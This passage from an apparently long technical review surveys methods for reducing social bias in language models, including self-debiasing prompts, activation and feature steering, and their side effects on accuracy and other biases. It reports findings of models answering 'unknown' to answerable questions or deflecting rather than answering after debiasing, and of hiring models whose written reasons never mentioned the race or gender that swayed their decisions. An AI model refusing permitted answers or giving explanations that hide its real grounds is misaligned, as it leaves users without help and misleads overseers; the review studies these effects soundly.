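This can be true even though perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at the same setting, meaning the model gave the correct next word about 18% less probability on average, because the two tests measure different things. Schick and colleagues calculated perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where only the word that comes next counts. If the method penalises "attack" in an article about a battle, perplexity rises. A model writing its own text can pick another word that reads just as well, and human raters wouldn't notice. The tests also used different prompts. Some of the unmodified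 model's continuations of toxic prompts just repeated the same insult or threat, so avoiding those may have made the text more readable.

The improvement in the ratings is weak evidence, though, because with 300 judgements for each version of the model, differences of four or five percentage points could be due to chance. The test suggests that the method causes no obvious damage over 20 tokens, but it can't detect problems that build up over several paragraphs.

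### Mixed results on stereotypes

Perspective API doesn't measure gender bias or most other social stereotypes, so Schick and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50%. They tested three BERT and RoBERTa models, which fill in missing words, and named one type of bias at a time in the prompt. With λ = 50, the overall scores improved for all three models, but the scores for sexual orientation got worse.

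| Model | All pairs, before | All pairs, after | Sexual orientation, before | Sexual orientation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.5 | 56.8 | 67.9 | 77.4 |
| BERT-large | 59.7 | 56.4 | 65.5 | 69.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 65.5 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 67.9 |

Schick and colleagues suspect that the prompt is poorly suited to the test. One pair of test sentences makes the same claim, that a group can't be trusted, about gay men and about straight men. Both sentences discriminate by sexual orientation, so a prompt that describes such discrimination can make both more likely, and the method may then penalise the wrong one. Some CrowS-Pairs categories also have only a few dozen examples, which makes their scores unstable. Still, the score got worse for all three models, so a user can't assume that naming a bias will reduce it.

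Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) made an early independent comparison of self-debiasing and four other methods in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, using BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. They judged self-debiasing the strongest, mainly because it improved nearly all the scores for gender, race and religion, whereas several other methods reduced one bias but worsened another.

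Self-debiasing brought modest improvements. On the small version of GPT-2, it lowered the StereoSet stereotype score for gender from 62.7 to 60.8, where 50 is ideal. SentenceDebias, which removes a gender direction from the model's representation of a sentence, lowered the score to 56.1 but more than doubled perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. Self-debiasing raised perplexity only to 31.9, the smallest increase of the five methods.

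Meade and colleagues describe self-debiasing's effect on language ability as minimal, but their figures don't clearly support this. GPT-2's StereoSet language score fell from 91.0 to 89.1, a larger drop than three of the other four methods caused. BERT's equivalent of perplexity rose by 23%. Meade and colleagues also warn that a small improvement in the stereotype score may just reflect a worse language model.

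This comparison is now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and couldn't hold a conversation. But the method still doesn't reduce bias in systems that use a model's internal vectors to classify text or rank documents, because it changes only the word probabilities, not the vectors.

### Asking a chat model to reconsider

Once chat models could follow instructions, researchers no longer needed access to word probabilities. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) proposed two methods that use only ordinary messages. In the first, the user asks the model to explain which answers to a question rely on invalid assumptions, then asks it to answer the question. In the second, called reprompting, the model answers first, and the user then tells it to remove any bias and answer again. Neither prompt names a particular group or stereotype.

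GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested on 15,556 of BBQ's ambiguous questions, where the right answer is always "unknown". In one example, a tutor has a Black student and a white student. One wants an A and the other just wants to pass, and the question is who wants the A. GPT-3.5 first chose the white student. When asked for an explanation, it wrote that the question wrongly links race to academic ambition, and then correctly answered "unknown".

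Both methods greatly reduced the bias score. Reprompting corrected 19.5% of all answers and changed only about 4% from right to wrong. The expanded version, *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues, 2025), found similar improvements on GPT-4o mini and LLaMA-3-8B. On questions about age, for example, reprompting lowered GPT-4o mini's bias score from 0.400 to 0.005.

The expanded version also covers BBQ's clear questions, whose text states the answer, and the results on them are much worse. The figures below for these questions come from adding up that version's counts for nine social groups.

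| Measure | Plain question | Explanation first | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, bias score on ambiguous questions | 0.136 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| GPT-3.5, ambiguous questions answered correctly | 70% | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, clear questions answered correctly | 89% | 44% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, clear questions answered correctly | 94% | 82% | 61% |

The two sets of questions are almost the same size, so GPT-3.5's accuracy over both sets fell from about 79% to 64% with explanations and 66% with reprompting. After reprompting, GPT-3.5 answered "unknown" to 43% of the clear questions, up from 3%, and GPT-4o mini did so for 38%. With explanations, GPT-3.5 answered "unknown" to only 13% of them. In most of its other errors, it must have chosen the wrong person or given an answer that didn't match any option.

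Gallegos and colleagues argue that a cautious answer may be better than a biased one when a model is uncertain. But these questions state who did what, so the model had little to be uncertain about. If a manager asked which of two employees had missed a deadline, and the records named one of them, answering "unknown" would be useless. Telling a model to remove bias from its answer also implies that the answer was biased, which may explain why it abandoned so many correct answers.

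Multiple-choice questions miss other kinds of bias. The 2024 version gives an example in which GPT-3.5 advised a male data engineer to focus on data modelling, cloud computing and machine learning. When a female data engineer asked the same question, it recommended technical skills in general, soft skills and problem-solving. Neither answer contains a stereotype that a simple test would detect. Prompts against bias can also fail in realistic hiring tasks, so good benchmark results don't guarantee that they will work in practice.

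### When self-correction makes answers worse

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found broader damage when they prompted models to correct their own answers. They tested four open models of seven or eight billion weights on six fairness benchmarks, science questions and school maths problems. Self-correction lowered every model's average score by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 81.8 to 67.2 in maths, which is unrelated to social bias. Its score rose from 33.5 to 57.8 on UnQover, a fairness test whose questions don't give enough information to answer them. GPT-3.5 similarly improved on unanswerable questions and got worse on answerable ones.

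To see why correction fails, researchers made each model begin its written reasoning with a stereotype, such as that a chief executive must be dominant, so the male candidate is better. In 12% to 33% of cases, the model then wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", as if to object. It usually reached the stereotyped conclusion anyway. The text so far strongly affects what a model writes next, so a biased first step tends to lead to arguments that support it.

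Feng and colleagues then trained a model to revise biased reasoning, starting with 20,000 annotated examples. Self-correction raised the trained versions' average score by 0.3 to 0.5 points instead of lowering it. These versions already scored high on their first answers, so most of the benefit came from the training.

### Borrowing from the psychology of prejudice

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) gave models more specific instructions. They adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, making each a three-step procedure. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines a person who contradicts it and adds details about that person. In the others, it replaces the stereotype with a fairer statement, looks for facts about the individual, takes that person's point of view or recalls a positive encounter with someone from the group.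 A language model has no encounters to recall, but the researchers claim only that the procedures are useful as instructions.

A model can be given a procedure in its prompt, learn it through a small amount of extra training, or use it to revise an answer it has already written. The training used 500 artificial examples of biased statements with corrections, plus 100 ordinary instructions. The three approaches and two combinations were tested on two Llama models and Qwen3.5-27B, using five bias benchmarks, and compared with eleven earlier methods.

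Revision alone and revision after training took the top two places in the average ranking on all three models. Training alone achieved little. On Llama-3.1-8B, it moved the CrowS-Pairs score only from 65.2 to 64.2, while training and revision together brought it to 49.1. The choice among the five techniques made little difference. Training on gender examples also reduced other kinds of bias, although an intervention against one bias can worsen another.

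Some of these gains look smaller on closer inspection. Raj and colleagues rank methods by their distance from the ideal score of 50, which hides whether a model has overshot it. With training and revision, Llama-3.1-8B's StereoSet score went from 58.3 to 43.9, so the model now prefers anti-stereotypes to stereotypes. Its distance from 50 fell only from 8.3 points to 6.1, and the 95% interval for that improvement includes zero. A prompt-only version with a worked example overshot further, scoring 20.9 on CrowS-Pairs.

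The same comparison independently tested the 2024 self-debiasing prompts. On ambiguous BBQ questions, they reduced the bias score (maximum 100) of Llama-3.3-70B from 7.0 to 2.7 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 5.7 to 0.5. But the score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.4 to 11.1, even though Gallegos and colleagues had reported clear improvements on the closely related LLaMA-3-8B. Evidently, results on one model don't reliably carry over to another, even within the same family.

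Raj and colleagues found no general loss of reasoning ability on two sets of science questions and a test of everyday cause and effect. Accuracy stayed level or improved in almost every case. The main exception was a drop on the cause-and-effect test when the prompt included a worked example. This conflicts with Feng and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.7 points lower on one of the same sets of science questions after self-correction. The two studies used different instructions, which could explain some of the gap. The scoring may also matter, since Raj and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, while Feng and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning. Neither result shows how well a model would perform in a long conversation.

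The effects were much larger in free text. Raj and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete 50 sentences designed to provoke hurtful answers, and GPT-5.5 graded the results. With training and revision, the harm score fell from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6. But the model became less harmful mostly by no longer answering. Its score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2, and its score for giving a specific, respectful answer fell from 1.66 to 0.14. Revision without training kept that last score at 1.24, but lowered harm only to 0.76.

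A larger test used 6,000 continuations of sentences about how people earn money or how others regard them. Another model classified each continuation as negative, neutral or positive towards the person. Revision had no clear effect on the overall share of negative descriptions, which went from 10.7% to 10.3%. It reduced the share in sentences about how others regard someone from 20.9% to 13.1%, but increased it in sentences about work from 0.5% to 7.5%. The unmodified model had usually described jobs in neutral terms, so there was hardly any negativity to remove.

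Putting the procedures in the prompt worked better on this test and cut negative descriptions to 5.6%. It also replaced neutral descriptions with flattering ones. In one case, the model wrote that a Black person earned money as an accomplished scientist and successful entrepreneur. In the sentences about how others regard someone, the unmodified model was negative about Black people in 34.2% of cases and white people in 11.8%. With the new prompt, the figures were 1.0% and 9.0%, so the model was now negative about white people more often. Averaged over three pairs of groups, however, the gap stayed at 9 percentage points.

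### The cost of extra passes

All of these methods except training require more computation for each answer. Schick and colleagues' method runs the model an extra time for every description at every word, so it becomes slow when a user wants to avoid many biases. The chat methods add a fixed number of messages, however many kinds of bias they cover. Gallegos and colleagues estimated the cost of answering the ambiguous BBQ questions with GPT-3.5 at $2.56 for plain answers, $5.65 with reprompting and $6.55 with explanations. Explanations cost more because the model reads the question twice, along with its own explanation.

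Revision in *Debias It Yourself* roughly doubles the waiting time. Raj and colleagues timed 100 inputs on a single graphics processor, with each output limited to 64 tokens, and found that the average rose from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2 to 14.6 seconds for Llama-3.3-70B. A service that shows users only the revised answer would also have to finish the whole draft before displaying the first word. Putting the procedure in the prompt avoids the second pass but makes the prompt longer. Training avoids both problems, but training alone had little effect on bias.

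## Removing or shifting concepts inside a language model

Steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, needs no second pass, but it requires a local copy of the model and a concept direction. Finding a direction can be quick. In *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025), it took about 100 seconds for models with seven or eight billion weights, and each stored direction took up less than 10 kilobytes. It is harder to make sure that the direction represents the intended concept and little else.

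### From example texts to a direction

The procedure starts with two sets of texts that ideally differ only in the concept. Two job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name make a good pair for race or gender. Any other consistent difference between the sets becomes part of the direction.

In *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, Dubey (2025) generated 70 neutral statements, such as "The engineer solved the problem efficiently", and 70 biased ones, such as "Women are too emotional to be CEOs", and ran them through GPT-2 Large. Unlike the neutral example, the biased one makes a general claim about a social group, so a direction built from such sentences may partly represent any mention of a group. Cui and Chen automatically build more closely matched pairs from questions that the model got wrong, joining each question to the right answer in one set and to the model's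 wrong answer in the other.

The next step is to choose a layer, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept in one layer's activations. Dubey trained a probe at every layer. Accuracy on unseen statements rose from 83.3% at layer 5 to 97.6% at layer 15 and 100% at layer 16, which Dubey then used for steering. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 42 statements, so the probe at layer 16 probably classified only one more statement correctly than the probe at layer 15.

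High probe accuracy shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the model uses it there. A change in one of the last layers also has few later layers to affect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which is not about bias, therefore steered at layer 40, halfway through the network and in the middle of the range where its probe worked well. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead used causal tracing, which corrupts the activations, then restores them layer by layer to see where the original output returns. The best layer also depends on the model and the bias. *CogBias* (2026) found that probes detected social biases less accurately than other biases, such as errors of judgement, and that the pattern across layers differed between models.

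The direction is usually the difference between two mean activations. Suppose two neutral texts produce the activations (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two biased texts produce (1, 3) and (1, 5). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 4), so the direction from biased to neutral is (2, −2). With many texts, random differences in topic and wording tend to average out.

A probe's weights also define a direction, but steering along it may work poorly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma-2 models. Probes detected concepts about as well as differences of means did, but steering along the probes' directions scored only 0.098 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for differences of means.

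The operation and its strength also have to be chosen. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made the model follow the user's instructions less well, so the strength has to balance the intended change against this loss. It also has to be tuned on examples outside the final test. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 7,000 sentence pairs to find a dialect direction, another 1,000 to compare six strengths, and 2,000 more to test the chosen one. *CogBias* tried 31 strengths at each of three layers, with 100 questions for each family of biases. The best of those 93 combinations will have scored well partly by chance, so it needs a test on new questions.

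Dubey's final test consists of three completions. For "Women are not suitable for", the steered model continued "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be", which is barely coherent and still excludes women. For "Men should always be the ones who", it wrote that men should start a row and women should let them. Dubey counts these as successes, but gives no bias score, perplexity or human ratings. The study shows how to carry out the procedure but is not evidence that steering reduces bias.

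Cui and Chen tested steering on three open models. They used three fifths of each dataset to build the direction, one fifth to choose the layer and strength, and the rest for testing. Across ten BBQ categories, their best method raised accuracy by 10.1% on average. When the prompt already contained ten worked examples, steering added about 3%. The bias directions had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Many of BBQ's correct answers are "unknown", so a direction built from wrong answers to BBQ may partly represent choosing "unknown".

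### Fixing race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a more practical task, choosing which job applicants to interview. They took 111 real information technology résumés and varied the name and pronouns on each to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The model then decided whether to interview each applicant. They measured the gap between two groups as the difference in their acceptance rates.

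Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was three paragraphs on the principles of fair hiring. These instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, where the average racial gap in four open models was below two points.

Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The racial gap in Mistral Small, an open model, grew to almost 12 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of six to nine points. On average, the gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text did not remove the gaps, and text from General Motors and Palantir also produced them.

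When the commercial models had to give reasons before deciding, most of the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the written reasons mentioned race or gender, even in a test where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender. An employer who checked only the explanations would therefore have missed the bias.

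To find the race and gender directions, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of scenarios written by a language model, each about a decision such as hiring or credit. For race, they averaged the activations for each group at every layer and subtracted one mean from the other. They divided each number in the result by its usual spread, which reduced the damage to some models, and scaled the vector to length 1. This gives a direction u. The neutral value b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u. While the model runs, the program replaces each activation v with

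v − (v·u_race − b_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender

Karvonen and Marks set the model's projections onto the race and gender directions to their midpoints at every token and in every layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the projections to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Unless the two directions are at right angles, correcting the gender projection also moves the race projection away from its midpoint.

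The table shows the racial gap in acceptance rates in percentage points, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean that Black applicants had a higher acceptance rate than white applicants, and negative numbers mean the reverse.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's text | With Meta's text, after editing | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
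| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |

The edit nearly removed the average gap in all four models. Three of them scored lower on MMLU by about one point or less, but Gemma-3 12B fell by 3.7 points, a noticeable loss of general ability.

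The averages understate the gaps under individual instructions because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. After editing, Mistral favoured white applicants by 3.2 points under one instruction and Black applicants by 1.8 under another. The average size of its gap, ignoring direction, was 1.9 points. The largest remaining gap with Meta's text was for gender. Under one instruction, Gemma-3 12B accepted women 5.4 points more often than men, up from 3.6 before the edit. That is 12 more acceptances for women, out of 222 applications for each gender, so some of the gap could be chance.

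The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that explains little of this rise. The model accepted about 48% of white applicants and 59% of Black applicants before the edit, and about 67% of both afterwards, which is higher than either group's original rate. Mistral's rates fell, from 34% for white applicants and 46% for Black applicants to about 33% for both. Fixing the activations at a midpoint evidently doesn't bring the acceptance rates to their midpoint. In simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, the acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

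The same directions worked when race was only implied. Karvonen and Marks added alumni groups to anonymous résumés, using either two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, or two mostly white ones, Georgetown and Emory. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured the Black institutions by 7.6 points. After editing, they favoured the mostly white ones by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively. Editing is useful here because removing names from the résumés would not have hidden this clue to race. Directions don't always carry over this well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier study of two smaller models that cut racial bias by about half but had poor results on new prompt templates.

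The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, and most of its prompts lack a detailed job description. The edit was possible only on the open models.

### Sparse-autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Taking a difference of means requires choosing a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features from activations without labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder approximates x by multiplying each feature's direction d by that feature's strength and adding the results. Training favours accurate reconstruction and few active features. A language model can then label each feature using texts in which that feature is active.

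Steering can add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation x, or fix the feature at a chosen strength α. If feature f has strength z_f and direction d_f, fixing it at α changes x to x + (α − z_f)d_f. Setting α to zero subtracts the feature's contribution.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of whether this could reduce social bias in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers selected 29 features from millions, with labels such as gender stereotypes, ageism, political ideologies and neutrality. They added each one at strengths between −20 and 20. Between −5 and 5, no feature greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU or on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at some settings the model became unusable.

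The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows how steering changed a model's responses to a request to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model offered several completions, most with "she" and one with "he". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" at strength 5, it gave a single completion with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a mostly female profession. At strength 12, it ignored the request and wrote about men in elementary teaching.

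On BBQ, raising the same feature's strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Judging by the label, one would expect gender bias to fall and age bias to stay the same. Anthropic points out that a label describes the texts in which a feature is active, not necessarily the effect of strengthening it. Strengthening a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias might make the model bring gender into its answers.

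Political features had similar side effects. Raising the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, and a left-wing feature reduced it by 47%. But the pro-life feature also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%.

Prompting can cause these side effects too. Durmus and colleagues also told the model in the prompt which view of abortion to hold, then asked about immigration. It gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% when told it generally opposed abortion. People who oppose either abortion or immigration often oppose both, and the model may have learned that association from their writing.

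The features "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" were more promising, as both tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the multiple perspectives feature from 0 to 5 reduced the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. BBQ accuracy stayed roughly the same with this feature but fell slightly with the neutrality feature. The neutrality feature may lower accuracy by making the model more likely to answer "unknown" even when the text states the answer, as happened when GPT-3.5 had to remove bias from its answers.

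Neutrality is also hard to tell from indecision on this kind of test. A feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets this result as neutral, but random answers would also give 50%.

The experiment had other weaknesses. Anthropic estimated each probability from only ten answers per question, so small changes may be noise. The steering affected how the model processed the user's question as well as its own reply. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

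### Later tests of feature steering

A 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues was discouraging. They asked models to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into the answer. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A light form of fine-tuning called LoRA scored 0.615, difference of means 0.239 and sparse-autoencoder features 0.165.

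Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that part of the problem was how features were chosen and labelled. They matched features to the topic tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and chose a separate strength for each remaining one. On several forums' topics, these features steered Gemma-2 9B about as well as LoRA, but not as well as a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for research than for products.

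These comparisons are consistent with the hiring results. They measure how well a method makes a model mention a topic, such as baseball, which is easy to request in a prompt. Getting a model to ignore an applicant's race is a different task, and prompts often failed to do this in Karvonen and Marks's test.

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) chose features that were more active when the model answered correctly, rather than relying on the features' labels. It then strengthened them and kept those that improved the model's answers. On Gemma-2 2B, this raised accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions from 59.5% to 66.0%, and on its clear questions from 75.4% to 76.5%. Self-correction prompts, in contrast, greatly reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on clear questions.

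However, much of this improvement may come from better handling of multiple-choice questions in general, rather than from reduced social bias. Accuracy on the ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 59.1% to 64.0% when Cho and colleagues selected features on MMLU, but only to 62.1% when they selected features on the ambiguous questions themselves.

It is still difficult to choose a feature that can be steered without disturbing others. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) found that measurements made before steering can partly predict the disturbance. In GPT-2 Small, for example, steering a feature tended to disturb others more when its direction was close to those of many other features. The best predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

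### Choosing between adding and fixing

Adding a direction suits open-ended text, where the aim is usually to change style or attitude. For example, a user who wants an essay to present more perspectives can increase the strength until the text reads well. There is no single correct amount of balance to set in advance, and forcing the same amount on every token could make the writing unnatural.

The aim in decisions about people is usually to give the same application the same answer, whatever the applicant's race. Adding a race direction to two applicants' activations would leave the difference between them unchanged, so Karvonen and Marks fixed the activations' projection onto that direction at a neutral value. Information about race may remain in other directions, as Gonen and Goldberg found for gender in word embeddings.

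Research in medicine shows both the appeal and the limits of removing the concept of race from a model. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two Gemma-2 models for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black. The most predictive feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening it made the smaller model judge patients at risk of becoming belligerent 51 percentage points more often, and the larger model 80 points more often. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed these rates by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

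Setting the feature for Black patients to zero reduced stereotypes in invented case histories. In the smaller model's case histories of cocaine abuse, the share of Black patients fell from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. In the larger model's case histories of uterine fibroids, the share fell from 99% to 73%. But the edit did not work reliably when the models assessed risks from real patient notes. One possible reason is that, unlike Karvonen and Marks, who edited every layer, Ahsan and Wallace edited a single feature in one layer, so the models could still use information about race in other features or layers.

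Ahsan and Wallace tested tasks where the answer should depend on the individual patient's history. They did not want the models to ignore race in every medical task. Gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids are more common in Black patients, so forcing a model to predict them equally often in every group could hide clinically relevant information.

A similar problem could arise in hiring. Fixing gender at a neutral value may help a model choose whom to interview, but the same edit could make it use the wrong pronoun when it writes to a referee about the applicant. Testing the model on yes-or-no hiring decisions or MMLU would not reveal that error. An employer could apply the edit only while the model screens applications, but would still need to test the model on both tasks.

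## What debiasing does to the rest of a language model

Debiasing can damage a language model in three ways, each of which needs its own test. It can make the model use the wrong pronoun in a letter about a job applicant, make it worse at language or reasoning in general, or change a bias that nobody was targeting, which researchers call spillover.

| Damage | Example after an edit against gender bias | Test |
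|---|---|---|
| Worse general ability | The model gets more chemistry questions wrong | MMLU, and perplexity on ordinary text |
| Changes in other biases | Stereotypes about religion become more likely | The same bias benchmark, run on every category |
| Changes close to the target | The model answers "unknown" although the text names the woman who missed a deadline | Questions where gender matters or the text states the answer, in several wordings |

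### General ability

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) compared the side effects of four debiasing methods on Mistral 7B, an open chat model. For each of eight kinds of bias in BBQ, they built a steering direction from 300 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair ending in a more stereotypical answer than the other, and added it to the activations near the middle of the network. The other three methods were a sentence in the prompt asking for fair answers, fine-tuning on the same BBQ questions, and a form of self-debiasing in which the model drafts several answers and returns the first that it judges unbiased.

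| Method | BBQ accuracy, average of eight biases | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 61.1% | 34.4% |
| Self-debiasing | 55.4% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4% | 27.3% |
| Steering | 65.0% | 46.8% |

Steering improved BBQ scores the most and lowered MMLU scores the least. The fine-tuned model scored little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing, and Siddique and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to BBQ. Adding an instruction about fairness also lowered the MMLU score, but one sentence is unlikely to erase a third of what a model knows, so the model may have declined to choose or answered in the wrong format.

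The steering directions also came from BBQ, and they helped less elsewhere. On StereoSet, the combined score rose by only one point on average, and for religion it fell from 87.6 to 83.5.

Studies disagree about how much steering harms general ability. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that the harm is often highly significant, and that many papers either don't measure it or underestimate it. But Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found in *STEERINGSAFETY* that scores on two reasoning tests typically moved by less than two percentage points. They had first discarded directions that strongly changed the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions, so their result covers only steering with that safeguard.

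*A Sober Look* recommends running small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring perplexity on high-quality text. Using both makes sense because a model could keep its score on MMLU, which only requires picking the right letter, and still write worse prose. Perplexity isn't a complete test of writing either, since Schick and colleagues' method raised it even though human raters found the text no less fluent.

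### When one bias falls and another rises

Most debiasing studies measure only the bias they target. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) targeted gender, race, religion and profession bias one at a time, and used StereoSet to measure all four after each run. They tested four debiasing techniques on ten open models with one to seven billion weights, from seven families including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Applying each technique to each bias in each model took 160 runs.

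| Technique | What it does | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Projects a concept direction out of the activations at the second-to-last layer | 35.0% |
| Activation patching | Does the same at the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | Tells the model to avoid the stereotype and gives examples of neutral statements | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | Changes weights in the second-to-last layer so that a stereotype and its opposite become equally likely | 72.5% |

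Only logit steering and activation patching manipulate a concept direction. Chand and colleagues computed this direction from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", or "Black person" and "White person", as the main direction in which the activations of each pair differed. Prompt debiasing names the concept in words, and the model determines how those words affect its output. BiasEdit learns its weight changes from examples of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, without isolating a concept.

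The targeted score fell in 78 of the 160 runs, or 49%. That overstates the success rate, because the ideal score is 50 and a fall from 52 to 40 counts as a success. A technique with random effects would also lower the score about half the time, so these counts are no evidence that the two concept-based techniques worked. BiasEdit did better, but it was trained on StereoSet examples, which is an advantage in a StereoSet test. Its results also varied far more than those of the other techniques.

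Steering may have done poorly partly because of how Chand and colleagues applied it. They intervened only in the last layers and always removed the whole projection, setting it to zero instead of a measured midpoint. Karvonen and Marks had much better results in hiring decisions when they edited every layer and used the midpoint. The study is therefore stronger evidence against this simple kind of projection than against steering in general.

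To judge overall harm, Chand and colleagues used StereoSet's combined score, which reflects both stereotyping and language ability. The targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of runs, while the untargeted categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements, or about 151 of 480. Some of those declines may reflect worse language ability rather than more bias. When they plotted the stereotype scores alone, they found many runs where the score for the targeted category fell while scores for others rose, and some where both fell.

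Debiasing could also lower the combined score for the category it targeted. Interventions against profession bias lowered the profession score by 3.16 points on average. Interventions against racial bias lowered the race score by 1.70 points and the profession score by 3.20.

After debiasing, the average language score fell in seven of the ten models, and it generally fell more in smaller models. One BiasEdit run greatly reduced a bias it did not target, but the language score dropped by more than 20%. The average stereotype score rose in Gemma-2B and DeepSeek-7B, and Qwen-3B became more stereotyped and less coherent.

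Religion showed the largest spillovers, both good and bad. Chand and colleagues suggest that the models' training text often discusses religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and particular jobs, so the concepts overlap inside the model. This is plausible, because changing a model along one direction also affects concepts whose directions overlap with it. But the test had only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race. One changed answer therefore moves the religion score by 1.3 points and the race score by only 0.1, which could also explain the large swings. Chand and colleagues acknowledge this, as well as criticism that some StereoSet items are badly written or don't describe a harmful stereotype.

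### Spillover from training against gender bias

Spillover also occurs with methods that don't manipulate concept directions. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested targeted alignment training, which changes a model's weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They trained three chat models on 7,694 pairs, all from BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on every BBQ category.

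Overall accuracy rose in every category for every model, but this looks less like a benefit when ambiguous and clear questions are scored separately, especially for physical appearance.

| Model | Ambiguous questions, before and after | Clear questions, before and after | All questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
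| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

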